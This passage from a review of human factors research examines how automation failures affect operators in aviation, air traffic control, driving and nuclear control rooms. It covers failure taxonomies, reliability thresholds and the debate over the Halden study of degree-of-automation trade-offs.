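Two experiments from the University of Western Australia tested the parts of such a system in simulated air traffic control. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, one aid highlighted possible conflicts and another resolved them, and each missed 6 of 30. Students with the resolving aid took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the missed conflicts than students with the highlighting aid, but did not miss significantly more of them. This fits the boundary hypothesis, although the experiment again compares showing information with carrying out an action, without testing an aid that only recommends one.

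Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, then combined the two aids. Each of the 192 participants experienced one failure, in one of four arrangements. The table compares how often participants missed the failure with the miss rate among those who had only the aid that resolved conflicts.

| Aids provided | What failed | Change in miss rate |
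|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | Baseline |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

When the highlighting kept working, people noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those with the resolving aid alone, presumably because a pair of aircraft that stayed highlighted and on course was easy to spot. When the highlighting missed the same conflict, people did worse than if they had never had it. Bowden and colleagues think people had come to rely on the highlights to know where to look.

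The result in the last row counts most against the boundary hypothesis. Failures of an aid that only gave information led to far more misses than failures of an aid that acted. When highlighting failed, misses were 27 points lower if people also had the resolving aid, although the combined system is more automated. This may be because people with highlighting alone were busy judging and resolving the highlighted pairs, while those with both aids had more time to look elsewhere.

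Highlighting and the status display in the icing study both count as information automation. The status display described a problem the pilot was already dealing with, but highlighting takes over the choice of what a person looks at, and so also what they ignore. If a highlight leaves something out, the person may never weigh that evidence.

Whether to layer the two aids therefore depends on how often they fail together. Let q be the probability that the highlighting also misses a conflict that the resolving aid has missed. Compared with the resolving aid alone, the layered system changes the miss rate by

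0.15q − 0.08(1 − q) = 0.23q − 0.08

This is negative, meaning fewer misses, when q is below about 0.35. The threshold is rough because it comes from one experiment with one failure per person, and it doesn't account for the gain in speed. But it shows why the highlighting needs its own source of information. If both aids predict flight paths from the same faulty data, q is close to 1 and the second aid adds false reassurance. This happened in the robotic arm's failure, where the guidance line used the same wrong coordinates as the autopilot and so could not expose the error.

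## How the kind and rarity of failure change the result

In the Berlin spacecraft simulator, the most automated aid left students slightly worse at controlling the oxygen by hand, but no more likely than students with other aids to follow a wrong diagnosis. The effect of more automation therefore depended on the kind of failure.

People use "automation failure" for at least five different events, which make different demands on the person:

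| Event | Example | Noticing | Diagnosing | Taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete loss | An autopilot disconnects | Easy if an alarm sounds | Can often wait | The main difficulty: the whole task, at once |
| Missed detection | An aid fails to highlight two converging aircraft | The main difficulty: nothing prompts the person | Judging whether the two will conflict | Only for that pair |
| Wrong advice | An aid blames the wrong valve | Requires checking the evidence | The main difficulty: finding the real fault | Only for that decision |
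| Correct operation on bad sensor data | An automatic throttle cuts power because an altimeter wrongly reads near zero | Hard, because the system follows its normal rules | The main difficulty: finding the false reading | Usually, after overriding the system |
| Operation outside design limits | A self-steering car reaches a road without lane markings | The main difficulty: knowing where the limits are | Little, for someone who knows the limits | Until conditions return to normal |

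The 2014 meta-analysis counted only complete losses of automation, so its failure scores mostly show how well people take over. They can't show how well people notice a missed conflict or recognize wrong advice. In the air traffic control simulator that Griffiths and colleagues used, an indicator showed that the automation was active, and it stayed the same when the automation missed a conflict. Participants could discover the failure only by finding the conflict themselves.

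Some failures have no clear beginning. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* (2026) analyses data from people who used automation to help them inspect smartphone screens for scratches. The automation became less reliable without warning. The paper estimates how far reliability must fall for people to have a 50 per cent chance of reporting a failure within a given time.

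### Sorting failures by mechanism

Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argued that researchers define failure either too narrowly or too broadly. A narrow definition counts only faults in the automation itself, and a broad one counts anything the automation does that surprises its operator. They proposed three categories:

- **Elementary failures** are confined to the automation. Causes include programming errors, broken hardware and lost power.
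- **Systemic failures** arise from how the automation and the systems around it work together. A sensor may supply false data, two automatic systems may work against each other, or the automation may run in conditions it was not designed for.
- **Human-automation interaction breakdowns** come from a design that does not suit its users, for example because it has hidden modes or gives misleading support.

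They kept a fourth group, human and organisational slips, separate from failures that the automation induces. An example is the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami. According to an accident analysis from MITRE, a US research organisation, the crew were absorbed in a landing gear problem when a light force on the control wheel switched off the function holding their altitude. The crew did not hear the altitude alert.

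The 2014 crash of Indonesia AirAsia Flight 8501 can illustrate an elementary failure. The autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected after power to the flight computers was interrupted, and the pilots lost control while flying by hand.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were systemic. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes the logic of MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when it seemed close to a stall. MCAS acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted, and a sensor reported that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It then adjusted the trim for 8.5 seconds, and repeated this for as long as the conditions held. On both flights the sensor reading was false, so the software, following its rules, pushed down the nose of an aircraft that was climbing normally.

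Boeing had expected pilots to recognise an MCAS failure as runaway trim, for which they had a checklist. But the instrument failures set off many alarms, and the pilots were already busy diagnosing those when MCAS acted. Their instruments did not show the sensor reading that would have explained the problem. A test in which MCAS failed without the other alarms would have made the pilots' job look much easier than it was.

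The clearest case of an interaction breakdown is Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed on approach to San Francisco in 2013. The pilots expected the automatic throttle to maintain their speed, but it had entered a mode in which it did not. *Human-Machine Interaction in Avionic Systems Automation* (Aydoğdu, 2025) examines the accident from a human factors perspective.

These accidents can fit more than one category. Randall Mumaw, who wrote a commentary on the taxonomy, described the Asiana crash in a way that fits two, because the throttle was also operating outside the conditions its designers had in mind. Skraaning and Jamieson had classed a partial loss of automation as a pilot's misconception. They say they still might, but they thought Mumaw's account of the AirAsia accident was a reason to expand the elementary category to include such a loss. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp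 Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) suggests labels that can overlap. For example, if operators don't understand a system because of poor training, the problem could be labelled both organisational and interaction. Chiou thinks this would help in practice, because the people responsible for each part would have to solve the problem together.

van Paassen and colleagues offer four classes of their own: basic, design-induced, coordination and systemic. They treat a broken sensor as a basic failure, whereas Skraaning and Jamieson call it systemic. Engineers may say that the sensor is not part of the automation, but operators lose the automation's help either way. The same boundary is at issue in the quarrel over whether a stuck valve counted as an automation failure in the nuclear control-room study.

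### Whether the categories predict performance

Shayne Loft, who co-wrote the air traffic control studies from Western Australia, asked how some of the categories differ. Faulty logic that produces inaccurate output is classed as an elementary failure, while misleading support from unreliable automation is classed as an interaction breakdown. Yet an operator might see the same wrong advice in both cases. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had sorted failures by mechanism, not by their effect on the operator. In an elementary failure the automation loses a function, and in a breakdown the interaction is badly designed. They also distinguished hidden modes, which designers usually create on purpose, from hidden errors in logic, which are unintentional.

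Loft gives an example that is harder to classify, in which advice becomes wrong because circumstances have changed. In experiments on controlling uncrewed vehicles, the software's recommendation may be out of date because a commander has new priorities or fog has closed a route. Loft finds no natural place for this failure in the taxonomy because the software works as intended and its sensors are sound. This kind of wrong advice is common, and a person can catch it only with information the software lacks.

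Endsley objected that she saw no evidence that people respond differently to the taxonomy's 13 kinds of failure, and no clear difference in outcomes among the 26 aviation accidents and incidents that Gawron had collected. Skraaning and Jamieson conceded that they had no such evidence. They said they were running simulator experiments to find out whether systemic failures cause difficulties for nuclear operators, and that they would look at remedies if so.

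Collections of accidents and incidents are poor evidence of how the effects of failures differ, because they leave out most of the failures that crews handled well. Experiments that expose similar people to different failures provide better evidence. The Berlin students' results depended on whether the aid gave wrong advice or was taken away. In the 2025 experiment by Bowden and colleagues, people missed far more conflicts when a highlighting aid failed than when a resolving aid failed. The direction of a fault can also matter. According to MITRE's review of failure-detection research, pilots in Ephrath and Curry's simulated landings took longer to notice faults in sideways control than in pitch control, at comparable workloads.

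However, these comparisons vary what the person has to notice or do, not where the fault lies. A pilot who must fly by hand after the autopilot quits has much the same task whether the cause was a broken wire or a programming error. The demands on the person therefore probably predict performance better than the three categories do. The taxonomy is more useful for inventing realistic test scenarios, which was its main purpose.

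### Which failures driving researchers simulate

Kanaan and Donmez tried the taxonomy on driving research. They found 164 studies that met their criteria and could place the failures from 93 of them:

| Category | Studies |
|---|---|
| Interaction breakdown, through unexpected or hidden modes | 82 |
| Takeovers that an elementary failure could have caused | 22 |
| Systemic failure | 2 |

The numbers add up to more than 93, so some studies are counted more than once. Skraaning and Jamieson had suggested that researchers simulate almost only sudden, unexplained losses of function, and they accepted that this count challenges that impression.

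It is hard to judge how much the kind of failure changes the result, because the same failure can be classed in different ways. If a simulated car stops steering at a roadworks and the driver does not know why, that could be classed as a hidden mode, a loss of function or operation outside design limits, depending on what the experimenters had in mind. It is more certain that few studies have tested systemic failures. Only two simulated the kind of event that brought down the 737 MAX aircraft.

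Kanaan and Donmez suggest several reasons for the usual choice of failures, including convenience, limited resources and uncertainty about how future cars will fail. Some research questions also don't require varied failures. Still, no one defended this choice as representative of real work in the 15 commentaries on the taxonomy.

### What reliability does to performance

Reliability is the share of cases that automation handles correctly. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined studies of diagnostic aids, which report whether something such as a fault or a threat is present. They estimated that when reliability was below about 70 per cent, people tended to do worse with the aid than without it.

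When people do worse with a poor aid than without one, this suggests that they keep using it, because they should do about as well if they ignored it completely. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes people depending on an aid less as it gets less reliable, but below about 75 per cent reliability they may still depend on it when they would do better to ignore it.

The exact threshold must vary with how much harm the errors do. In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, pilots stalled in 18 per cent of cases with accurate information, 89 per cent with inaccurate information and 30 per cent with no aid. With an aid of reliability r, the expected stall rate is

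18r + 89(1 − r) = 89 − 71r

At the experiment's reliability of 0.7, this is about 39 per cent, which is worse than having no aid. Performance with the aid equals performance without it at r ≈ 0.83. This estimate assumes that pilots would react to errors the same way if errors were rarer, which is doubtful. Still, it shows why 70 per cent is not a safe target for every system.

A percentage also may not show what the designers counted. The automation in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment was 80 per cent reliable because it dealt correctly with 24 of 30 conflicts. If only 1 per cent of aircraft pairs were on course to conflict, an aid that never reported a conflict would be right about 99 per cent of pairs but useless for detecting conflicts.

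Misses and false alarms also affect people differently. Researchers distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, not acting when no alarm sounds. In experiments by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both. An aid tuned to miss almost nothing may therefore sound so many false alarms that people stop responding to the real ones.

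### Why people miss rare failures

The 70 per cent threshold applies to overall performance, which combines the cases where the automation works with those where it fails. As a system becomes more reliable, overall performance can improve while performance during a failure gets worse, because people have less reason to check a system that almost always works. They also have to stay alert for something that hardly ever happens, and they may read an ambiguous sign as normal because similar signs always have been.

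In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people controlled a simulated aircraft while automation watched for malfunctions. For some participants the automation's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, and for others it alternated every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting malfunctions the automation missed. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or changing. The experiment is often cited as evidence of complacency, but it compared steady with changing reliability, so it doesn't show by itself that rarer failures are harder to catch.

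People can become worse at catching failures and still have fewer accidents if the failures are rare enough. In a hypothetical example, people catch 80 per cent of failures when an aid is 80 per cent reliable, but only 40 per cent when it is 99 per cent reliable. Over 100 cases, they would miss an average of 4 failures with the less reliable aid and 0.6 with the more reliable one. The more reliable aid is therefore safer overall if all failures are equally serious.

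### First failures

Loft points out that people often miss the first failure of a system and do better on later ones. A change in the estimated failure rate seems too small to explain this. Someone who started with no idea of the rate could estimate it as

(failures + 1) / (cases + 2)

After 100 successes and no failures, the estimated chance that the next case fails is 1/102, or about 1.0 per cent. If that case does fail, the estimate rises to 2/103, or about 1.9 per cent. That rise alone would justify only a little more checking. But people also learn from the first failure that the system can fail, what a failure looks like and what to do about it, and by the fifth they have practised responding.

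In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman gave each participant only one failure in a 30-minute session, so no one had practice from earlier failures. One group performed three flight tasks at once (tracking, managing fuel and monitoring the engines), a second only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. People doing all three flight tasks were worse at detecting the automation's failure than at detecting engine malfunctions under manual control. Automation can therefore make detection worse even without repeated failures.

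The timing of the failure mattered too. In both the three-task group and the simple vigilance group, more people detected the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. Those who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late. Competing tasks can't fully explain this difference, since the simple vigilance group had none. Monotony may have worn that group down, while the engine display was perhaps interesting enough to hold people's attention.

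Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, tested whether people need to experience failures to become more careful. In simulated air traffic control, participants met one conflict that the automation missed. They were told how reliable to expect the automation to be, and for some of them the expected reliability varied during the session. They were better at detecting the failure when it came while expected reliability was low. Trust rose as the session went on without a failure, and people with automation felt less engaged. Their workload fell, but they did no better on their other tasks.

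Designers may therefore be able to help even operators who have never seen the automation fail, by warning them when it is entering difficult conditions. But operators who are told all day that reliability is low have no better idea of when to look.

Single-failure experiments need many participants, because each person provides only one detection or miss. Suppose 80 per cent of people detect a failure with one system and 50 per cent with another. An experiment would need about 39 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of finding that difference. The 2025 experiment by Bowden and colleagues had an average of 48 people in each of its four arrangements, which is enough to find large effects but not modest ones.

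Professionals are harder to recruit, and Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 experiment had 20 air traffic controllers. Loft also counts it among the few experiments with a single failure. The controllers tended to do better by hand than with the aid when it failed (p = 0.14). This result is too uncertain to be strong evidence for or against the trade-off, though Endsley reads it as support. The controllers also always used the unreliable aid last, so fatigue or practice could have affected the comparison.

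### What a schedule of failures teaches participants

Most experiments present several failures, because this gives more data per person. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, the automation failed twice in each of three half-hour scenarios. Participants had already practised by hand for half an hour and knew that detecting failures was part of the job. If they missed a conflict, an alarm sounded when the aircraft came too close, so they learned from each missed failure to watch for the next one.

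Frequent failures in an experiment can teach participants to check everything, but a controller whose automation fails once in several years gets no such training. These experiments may therefore understate how badly people handle a failure of highly reliable automation. They may also understate the difference in recovery between more and less automated systems, since participants who check everything could do well with both. If the training helps both groups equally, the difference would remain, but both groups would perform better in the experiment than they would at work.

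*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020) studied cars that stop steering correctly without warning. It classified the failures by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. Researchers have to repeat failures several times at each level of urgency to measure a driver's typical response and how much it varies. But drivers who keep meeting a few types of failure may become highly practised at responding to them.

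Random failures create the opposite problem. Loft says that in most experiments, including his own, participants can learn only how often the automation fails. They can't work out why it missed one pair of aircraft and not another. In the aviation and defence work he has observed, reliability depends on the circumstances, and experienced operators learn to predict when they will need to step in. A driver may know, for example, that a car's cameras work poorly in low sun.

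Experiments that remove those cues can make people look worse at recovery than they would be in practice. In a driving experiment at the University of Toronto, people put their hands on the wheel sooner and had better situation awareness when failures were predictable. Experiments with unexplained failures may therefore overstate how much automation impairs recovery, at least for failures that follow a pattern operators have had time to learn, unlike those the 737 MAX pilots faced.

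One experiment can have both biases. Teaching people to expect failures inflates their performance, while hiding the causes depresses it. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out, because the size of each depends on the task. A fairer test would give each participant a long period of reliable automation followed by one failure, and would give half of them a cue beforehand. It would repeat this at two or more degrees of automation.

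Existing data from the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues could help show whether repeated failures hide part of the trade-off, because each of the 204 students faced at least six failures. Repetition is probably hiding part of it if the more automated group's disadvantage was largest on the first failure and shrank by the sixth. The comparison would need to allow for fatigue and for some conflicts being harder to spot than others.

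## The nuclear control-room study that did not find the trade-off

Most of the evidence for the trade-off comes from students who had practised a simulated task for a few hours. Nuclear plant operators hold licences, work in crews and follow written procedures, and one fault in their plant can quickly lead to others. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the trade-off's predictions with such crews and did not find that more automation made them worse at handling a failure. On one measure, more automation improved the crews' situation awareness.

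The study drew three published critiques over the next four years. Much of the argument was about whether it had tested the trade-off at all.

### Eight crews and a stuck valve

The paper's data come from an experiment that Jamieson and Skraaning date to 2002 in a slide presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). Colleagues ran the experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, and the two researchers later reanalysed the results. Wickens and colleagues note that nobody had planned it as a test of the trade-off.

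Eight crews of three operators worked in a full-scope simulator, which models the whole plant and not just one system. They used a computerised procedure system, software that guides operators through a procedure and can take over some of the steps. It had a manual version and three increasingly automated ones, and each crew used all four. The scenario had three phases:

1. **Test.** The crew carried out a routine test of the pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. This involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves and checking that the relief valves they control had closed. One pilot valve failed, which left its relief valve stuck open. The automation could not go on to the next step. The crew could solve the problem by closing a block valve coupled to the stuck one.
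2. **Disturbance.** Something else went wrong, such as a leak in the turbine hall or the loss of a cooling pump, and the plant needed its relief system. The crew now had to close the block valve quickly, or the temperature would fall rapidly and the reactor would lose coolant.
3. **Shutdown.** The reactor shut down automatically. This set off the relief system again, and the crew had to deal with the stuck valve once more.

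The scenario had four variants, each with a different faulty valve and a different disturbance. The experimenters randomly assigned the variants to the four versions of the procedure system.

| Outcome | Prediction for more automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Falls | Rose (p = 0.01 for a linear trend) |
| Workload | Falls | No significant effect |
| Response time and task performance | Worsen after a failure | No significant effect |
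| Operators' ratings of their cooperation with the automation | Disputed | Worse |
| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop problems | Disputed | More problems |

The researchers describe the awareness effect as accounting for 30 per cent of the variation in scores. That figure applies only to the linear trend, after removing stable differences between operators. The slides also give an F value of 2.68, with 3 and 63 degrees of freedom, for any difference among the four versions. The share of variation on that broader measure is

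3 × 2.68 / (3 × 2.68 + 63) ≈ 0.11

The same calculation gives 0.41 for the cooperation ratings and 0.20 for the out-of-the-loop ratings. Automation therefore had a larger effect on how operators felt about their work than on their measured awareness.

The 63 degrees of freedom also suggest that the analysis treated 22 operators as separate cases. Operators in the same crew experienced the same events and talked to each other, so their answers were probably not independent. If so, the evidence for the awareness result is somewhat weaker than the p-value of 0.01 suggests.

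### Whether the automation failed

Wickens and colleagues published five objections in the same issue of the journal. Their first was that the failure was in a valve rather than the procedure system. In their view, a proper test would make the system disappear, suggest wrong steps, or fail to report a critical problem. They thought it plausible that a working procedure system would help a crew deal with a broken valve, and that a more automated one would help more.

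The two researchers answered all five objections in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and developed their answer to this objection in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*. They argued that automation depends on the equipment around it, and that here the broken valve stopped the procedure system from continuing. Endsley agreed with Wickens's other four objections but sided with the two researchers on this one, because many real failures are like this.

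A crew whose automation cannot continue does have an automation problem, whatever the cause. But the procedure system stopped without giving wrong advice, so the study can't show how crews would respond to a system that presented wrong advice as correct. That kind of failure harmed pilots' performance the most in the icing experiment.

Jamieson and Skraaning also changed how they classified the result. In 2018, they listed this experiment in a table of realistic studies, scoring it 0 for routine performance and leaving the column for return-to-manual performance empty. Two years later, they reported the lack of an effect as a finding about failure performance. The earlier classification fits Wickens's reading, in which crews were using a working aid to manage a plant fault. If the same result can count as routine or failure performance, it is a weak test of a claim about the difference between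 them.

### No measure of routine work

By 2020 the researchers had stated that the study did not measure routine performance. Wickens and colleagues objected that the trade-off involves both routine performance and failure recovery, so a study of only one cannot fully test it.

This objection is partly right. Testing whether people cope worse with failures of more automated systems does not require routine data. But if the more automated versions took over little of the work, there would be little reason to expect a loss in performance when they stopped. Routine data would have helped to show whether the four versions differed enough to expect one.

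Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describe an earlier experiment, also from 2002, that did measure both routine and failure performance. It used a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF. Routine work was more efficient with automated procedures (p = 0.014), and automation had no detectable effect on failure performance, awareness or workload. A routine gain with no loss in failure performance would be the strongest evidence against the trade-off. However, the degrees of freedom imply only six participants. According to the slides, participants worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. The slides also describe most of them as engineers rather than licensed operators, but a table comparing studies in the same slides lists them as licensed operators.

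### Knowing what matters and knowing what is happening

The awareness measure attracted the most criticism. After each scenario, operators rated how important each of eight process parameters had been, from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important). Plant experts had judged the parameters beforehand, and the researchers scored each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the experts.

Wickens and colleagues replied that an operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. They also thought the questionnaire partly measured general knowledge of the plant. Endsley added that nobody had validated it and that operators filled it in too late, when they might already have worked out what had gone wrong. Loft also doubted that it captured the awareness operators need while monitoring automation.

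Some of these criticisms are weaker than others. General knowledge can't easily explain the trend, because the same operators used all four versions and did not become more knowledgeable each time the automation increased. The overlap Endsley noted between the four versions' confidence intervals is weak evidence that the versions did not differ, because those intervals include variation between operators, which the statistical test removes.

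The researchers replied that no awareness measure is sufficiently validated for process control. They said the questionnaire grew out of an eye-tracking measure, which recorded whether operators looked at the displays that experts considered important. In two studies, the eye-tracking measure correlated with a conventional test of awareness at about 0.5 in magnitude. This gives some support to the idea behind the questionnaire, but the questionnaire itself was not what those correlations tested.

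They also argued that the stuck valve came up throughout the scenario, so operators did not have to recall an isolated event. This addresses the concern about memory better than the one about timing, because a crew could be slow to notice the open valve, suffer the consequences for ten minutes, and still give excellent answers at the end.

Wickens's main point therefore stands. The study found that operators using more automation had a better idea of which parameters mattered. It did not measure whether they knew the current values of those parameters when the valve stuck, which they would need to know to recover quickly. The researchers' complaint about double standards was fair, since the 2014 meta-analysis had also counted indirect measures of awareness, including errors. That is a reason to be more cautious about both sets of results.

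### Whether eight crews are enough

A comparison between two versions of the procedure system uses eight pairs of scores. With that many pairs, a test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences. The test would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about three times in four. A test for a trend across all four versions would be somewhat more sensitive, but Wickens and colleagues had good reason to ask about statistical power.

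The researchers accepted that statistical power might have been low for response time and task performance. They added equivalent data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and repeated the analysis. The effects were still not significant, with p = 0.78 for response time and p = 0.70 for task performance. They put the power of this larger analysis at 0.94. Endsley repeated the criticism about sample size in 2024 without discussing the reanalysis.

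The reanalysis is good evidence against the claim that the study was too small to find anything, but weaker evidence against the claim that it could have missed a modest effect. Power depends on the size of the effect, so a study with a power of 0.94 for a large effect can still be likely to miss a small one. The researchers suspect that any effects outside the laboratory are trivially small, but a non-significant result can't establish that by itself.

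Loft proposed using Bayesian statistics for this problem. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. A p-value of 0.78 could mean either that there is good evidence for no effect or that there is too little data to tell. A Bayes factor can distinguish between these. On the scale Loft cites, a factor above 3 is weak evidence and a factor above 10 is strong evidence.

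A simplified example shows what to expect from eight crews. Suppose that n crews each use two versions, and that the average difference between the versions turns out to be exactly zero. The rival hypothesis is that there is an effect, which could be in either direction and has a typical size of τ standard deviations. If effects follow a normal distribution around zero, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is

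√(1 + nτ²)

| Crews | Typical effect expected (τ) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 1 | 5.7 |

Even a perfect null result from eight crews would be weak evidence that automation has no effect, though it would rule out large effects more convincingly than modest ones. The reanalysis used more data and should be more informative, but nobody seems to have published a Bayes factor for it.

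The two researchers were wary of the proposal because the result depends on prior beliefs, which can be subjective. This is a real problem, since the same eight crews in the table give 1.7 or 3.0 depending on the effect one expected. But an analyst can report the result for several values of τ and let readers choose. Loft also suggested reanalysing the older field studies this way, which would show how much evidence their null results provide.

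### What the operators reported

As automation increased, operators reported poorer cooperation with it and more out-of-the-loop problems. Wickens and colleagues criticized the paper for collecting these ratings and then discounting them, even though the ratings were statistically reliable and bore directly on the trade-off.

The researchers replied that there would be no reason to run experiments if they trusted operators' opinions blindly. The trade-off is a prediction about how people perform, not how well they feel they are cooperating with a machine. Operators may also have disliked the automation because it was new to them. Loft gave the ratings more weight, arguing that experts know a lot about their own limits and that their unease could mean a harder or less expected event would have overwhelmed them.

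Loft's suggestion is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. Crews may also have kept up their performance by working harder, but then their workload ratings should have risen, and the study found no such effect. The operators' other ratings are therefore evidence that they noticed a drawback, but not that it affected the plant. Those ratings still make it hard to defend the paper's statement that its results "fail to provide any support" for the trade-off.

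### Surprise and competing tasks

Endsley argued that crews would have expected a fault after the first one, since every scenario included a stuck valve. She also complained that the paper did not test for order effects. Four versions can come in 24 orders, and eight crews can cover at most a third of them.

The researchers had randomised the order for each crew, which is standard for this kind of design, but they conceded that a more systematic method would have been good practice. They also said that crews had not simply learned the answer. Some never discovered that they should close the block valve, others realised this late, and some had to work it out again in a later variant.

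This deals with the worry that every crew was performing near its best by the second scenario, but it doesn't make later failures unexpected. Only a crew's first scenario can show how it handles an unexpected failure, and with eight crews and four versions, that is an average of two crews per version. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about first failures, which people tend to handle worst.

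Endsley's claim that the crews had no competing tasks is much weaker. She thought operators working through a checklist with nothing else to do were unlikely to fall out of the loop, and that better awareness under high automation was roughly what one would expect. The researchers called this "grossly incorrect". Their operators had to watch the whole plant for deviations while diagnosing several problems that built up in parallel. That is at least as demanding as many of the second tasks in laboratory studies. But watching the rest of the plant could help a crew understand the stuck valve, while watching an unrelated gauge usually can't help with the main task.

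Endsley also suggested that a procedure is less vulnerable than continuous control, and that a clear display might have protected the crews. The researchers answered that the trade-off makes universal predictions, so its supporters should either demonstrate it in realistic settings or change the model. Endsley regards it as a statement about probabilities, which a few exceptions can't refute. Her version is easier to believe but less useful to a designer who needs to know whether a particular control room is one of the exceptions.

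### The other realistic studies

Jamieson and Skraaning did not rest their case on one experiment. They pointed out that the four experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis without student participants showed little sign of the trade-off. Endsley went back to three of these and found that they were very small or leaned towards the trade-off:

| Study | Participants | Result | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues (2009) | 6 military personnel, routing uncrewed aircraft | Slower with more automation when it was unreliable | 0.16 |
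| Cummings and Mitchell (2007) | 3 military personnel at each level of automation | Worse at a high level, especially when plans changed often | 0.07 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) | 20 air traffic controllers | Better by hand than with an unreliable aid | 0.14 |

An experiment with three people per condition can't provide much evidence that automation has no effect. Calhoun and colleagues blamed their small sample for the lack of a significant result. Their participants were also new to the task, so the study doesn't show how experts perform.

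But Endsley's reading overstates the support for the trade-off in places. The meta-analysis had no failure score for Cummings and Mitchell's experiment and treated its performance data as routine. If that classification is right, the worse performance with more automation contradicts the first prediction. Calhoun's experiment has the same problem, since its routine score in the meta-analysis was strongly negative.

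The air traffic control study is the most informative of the three because its participants were professionals doing something close to their own job. The meta-analysis scored it 0 on all six outcomes. But Endsley reports that the aid significantly improved controllers' performance in normal conditions (p = 0.01) and that the study did not measure awareness, so at least two of those zeros are questionable. The corrected results, with a clear gain in routine performance and a possible loss when the aid failed, look more like the trade-off than the original scores do.

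The fourth experiment is Sarter and Schroeder's icing study. Its only score in the meta-analysis is a perfect one for routine performance, which leaves out the harm that wrong advice did to these pilots. That score therefore does not show that professionals in realistic simulators are immune.

The two researchers also looked for out-of-the-loop problems in a different way, described in their slides. They used data from a 2009 experiment at Halden in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the data for unusually poor performance, then used video, simulator logs and interviews to check whether the crew had lost track of what was happening. They identified 17 probable cases, but after experts examined these, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

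This is interesting because the automation was far more extensive than a procedure system, and operators were not used to it. But the search started with crews that had performed unusually badly and could only remove cases at each step, so it would have missed a crew that lost track but performed adequately. The slides also don't describe a comparison with less automation, so the experiment can't show whether less would have led to better recovery.

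### What accident records can add

Endsley argued more broadly that accidents prove the problem is real. She classified the 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation that Gawron had collected. By her classification, 58 per cent involved crews who were out of the loop or had lost awareness, 27 per cent involved confusion about what the automation was doing, and roughly a third involved difficulty in operating it. Some fell into more than one group. The crews were experienced and their aircraft were complex, so these problems can't be a product of artificial laboratory tasks.

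That is a good argument against anyone who thinks experts never lose track of automation. It doesn't show how much losing track raises the risk of an accident, because the list has no comparison group of uneventful flights. Let b be the share of comparable flights on which the crew is out of the loop. If 58 per cent of accidents involve such crews, their risk relative to other crews is

(0.58 / 0.42) × (1 − b) / b

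The risk is about 5.5 times as high if crews are out of the loop on 20 per cent of flights, but no higher if they are out of the loop on 58 per cent. Nobody knows the actual percentage. Investigators who know that a flight ended badly may also be quicker to decide that its crew had lost awareness.

Even if b were known, settling the argument about degrees of automation would require knowing how often crews with less automated aircraft recover from similar failures and how many accidents the automation prevented.

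### Newer control-room experiments

Operators of new reactors may have to rely on automation more than operators do today. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes an economic need to consider more automation as advanced reactors near deployment. Recent experiments have mostly examined whether that automation would reduce operators' workload.

In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) had students work alone through an emergency procedure with two levels of automation. Under management by consent, the system acted when the student approved. Under management by exception, it mostly ran by itself, but the student could intervene.

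| Measure | By consent | By exception | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload rating | 22.2 | 25.4 | No |
| Time pressure rating | 19.1 | 28.1 | Yes |
| Accuracy on a second task | 58.9 | 65.1 | No |
| Reaction time on the second task | 12.5 s | 10.1 s | Yes |

More automation therefore made students feel more rushed, although they responded faster to the second task. They possibly felt rushed because the system set the pace under management by exception and they had to keep up. The ratings did not show the fall in workload that the trade-off predicts.

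Schreck and colleagues also compared their management-by-consent group with students in an earlier experiment without automation, who had reported a higher workload (30.9 against 22.5). This result fits the prediction better, but the earlier students had worked in crews of three and done the steps in a different order, so the difference may have little to do with automation.

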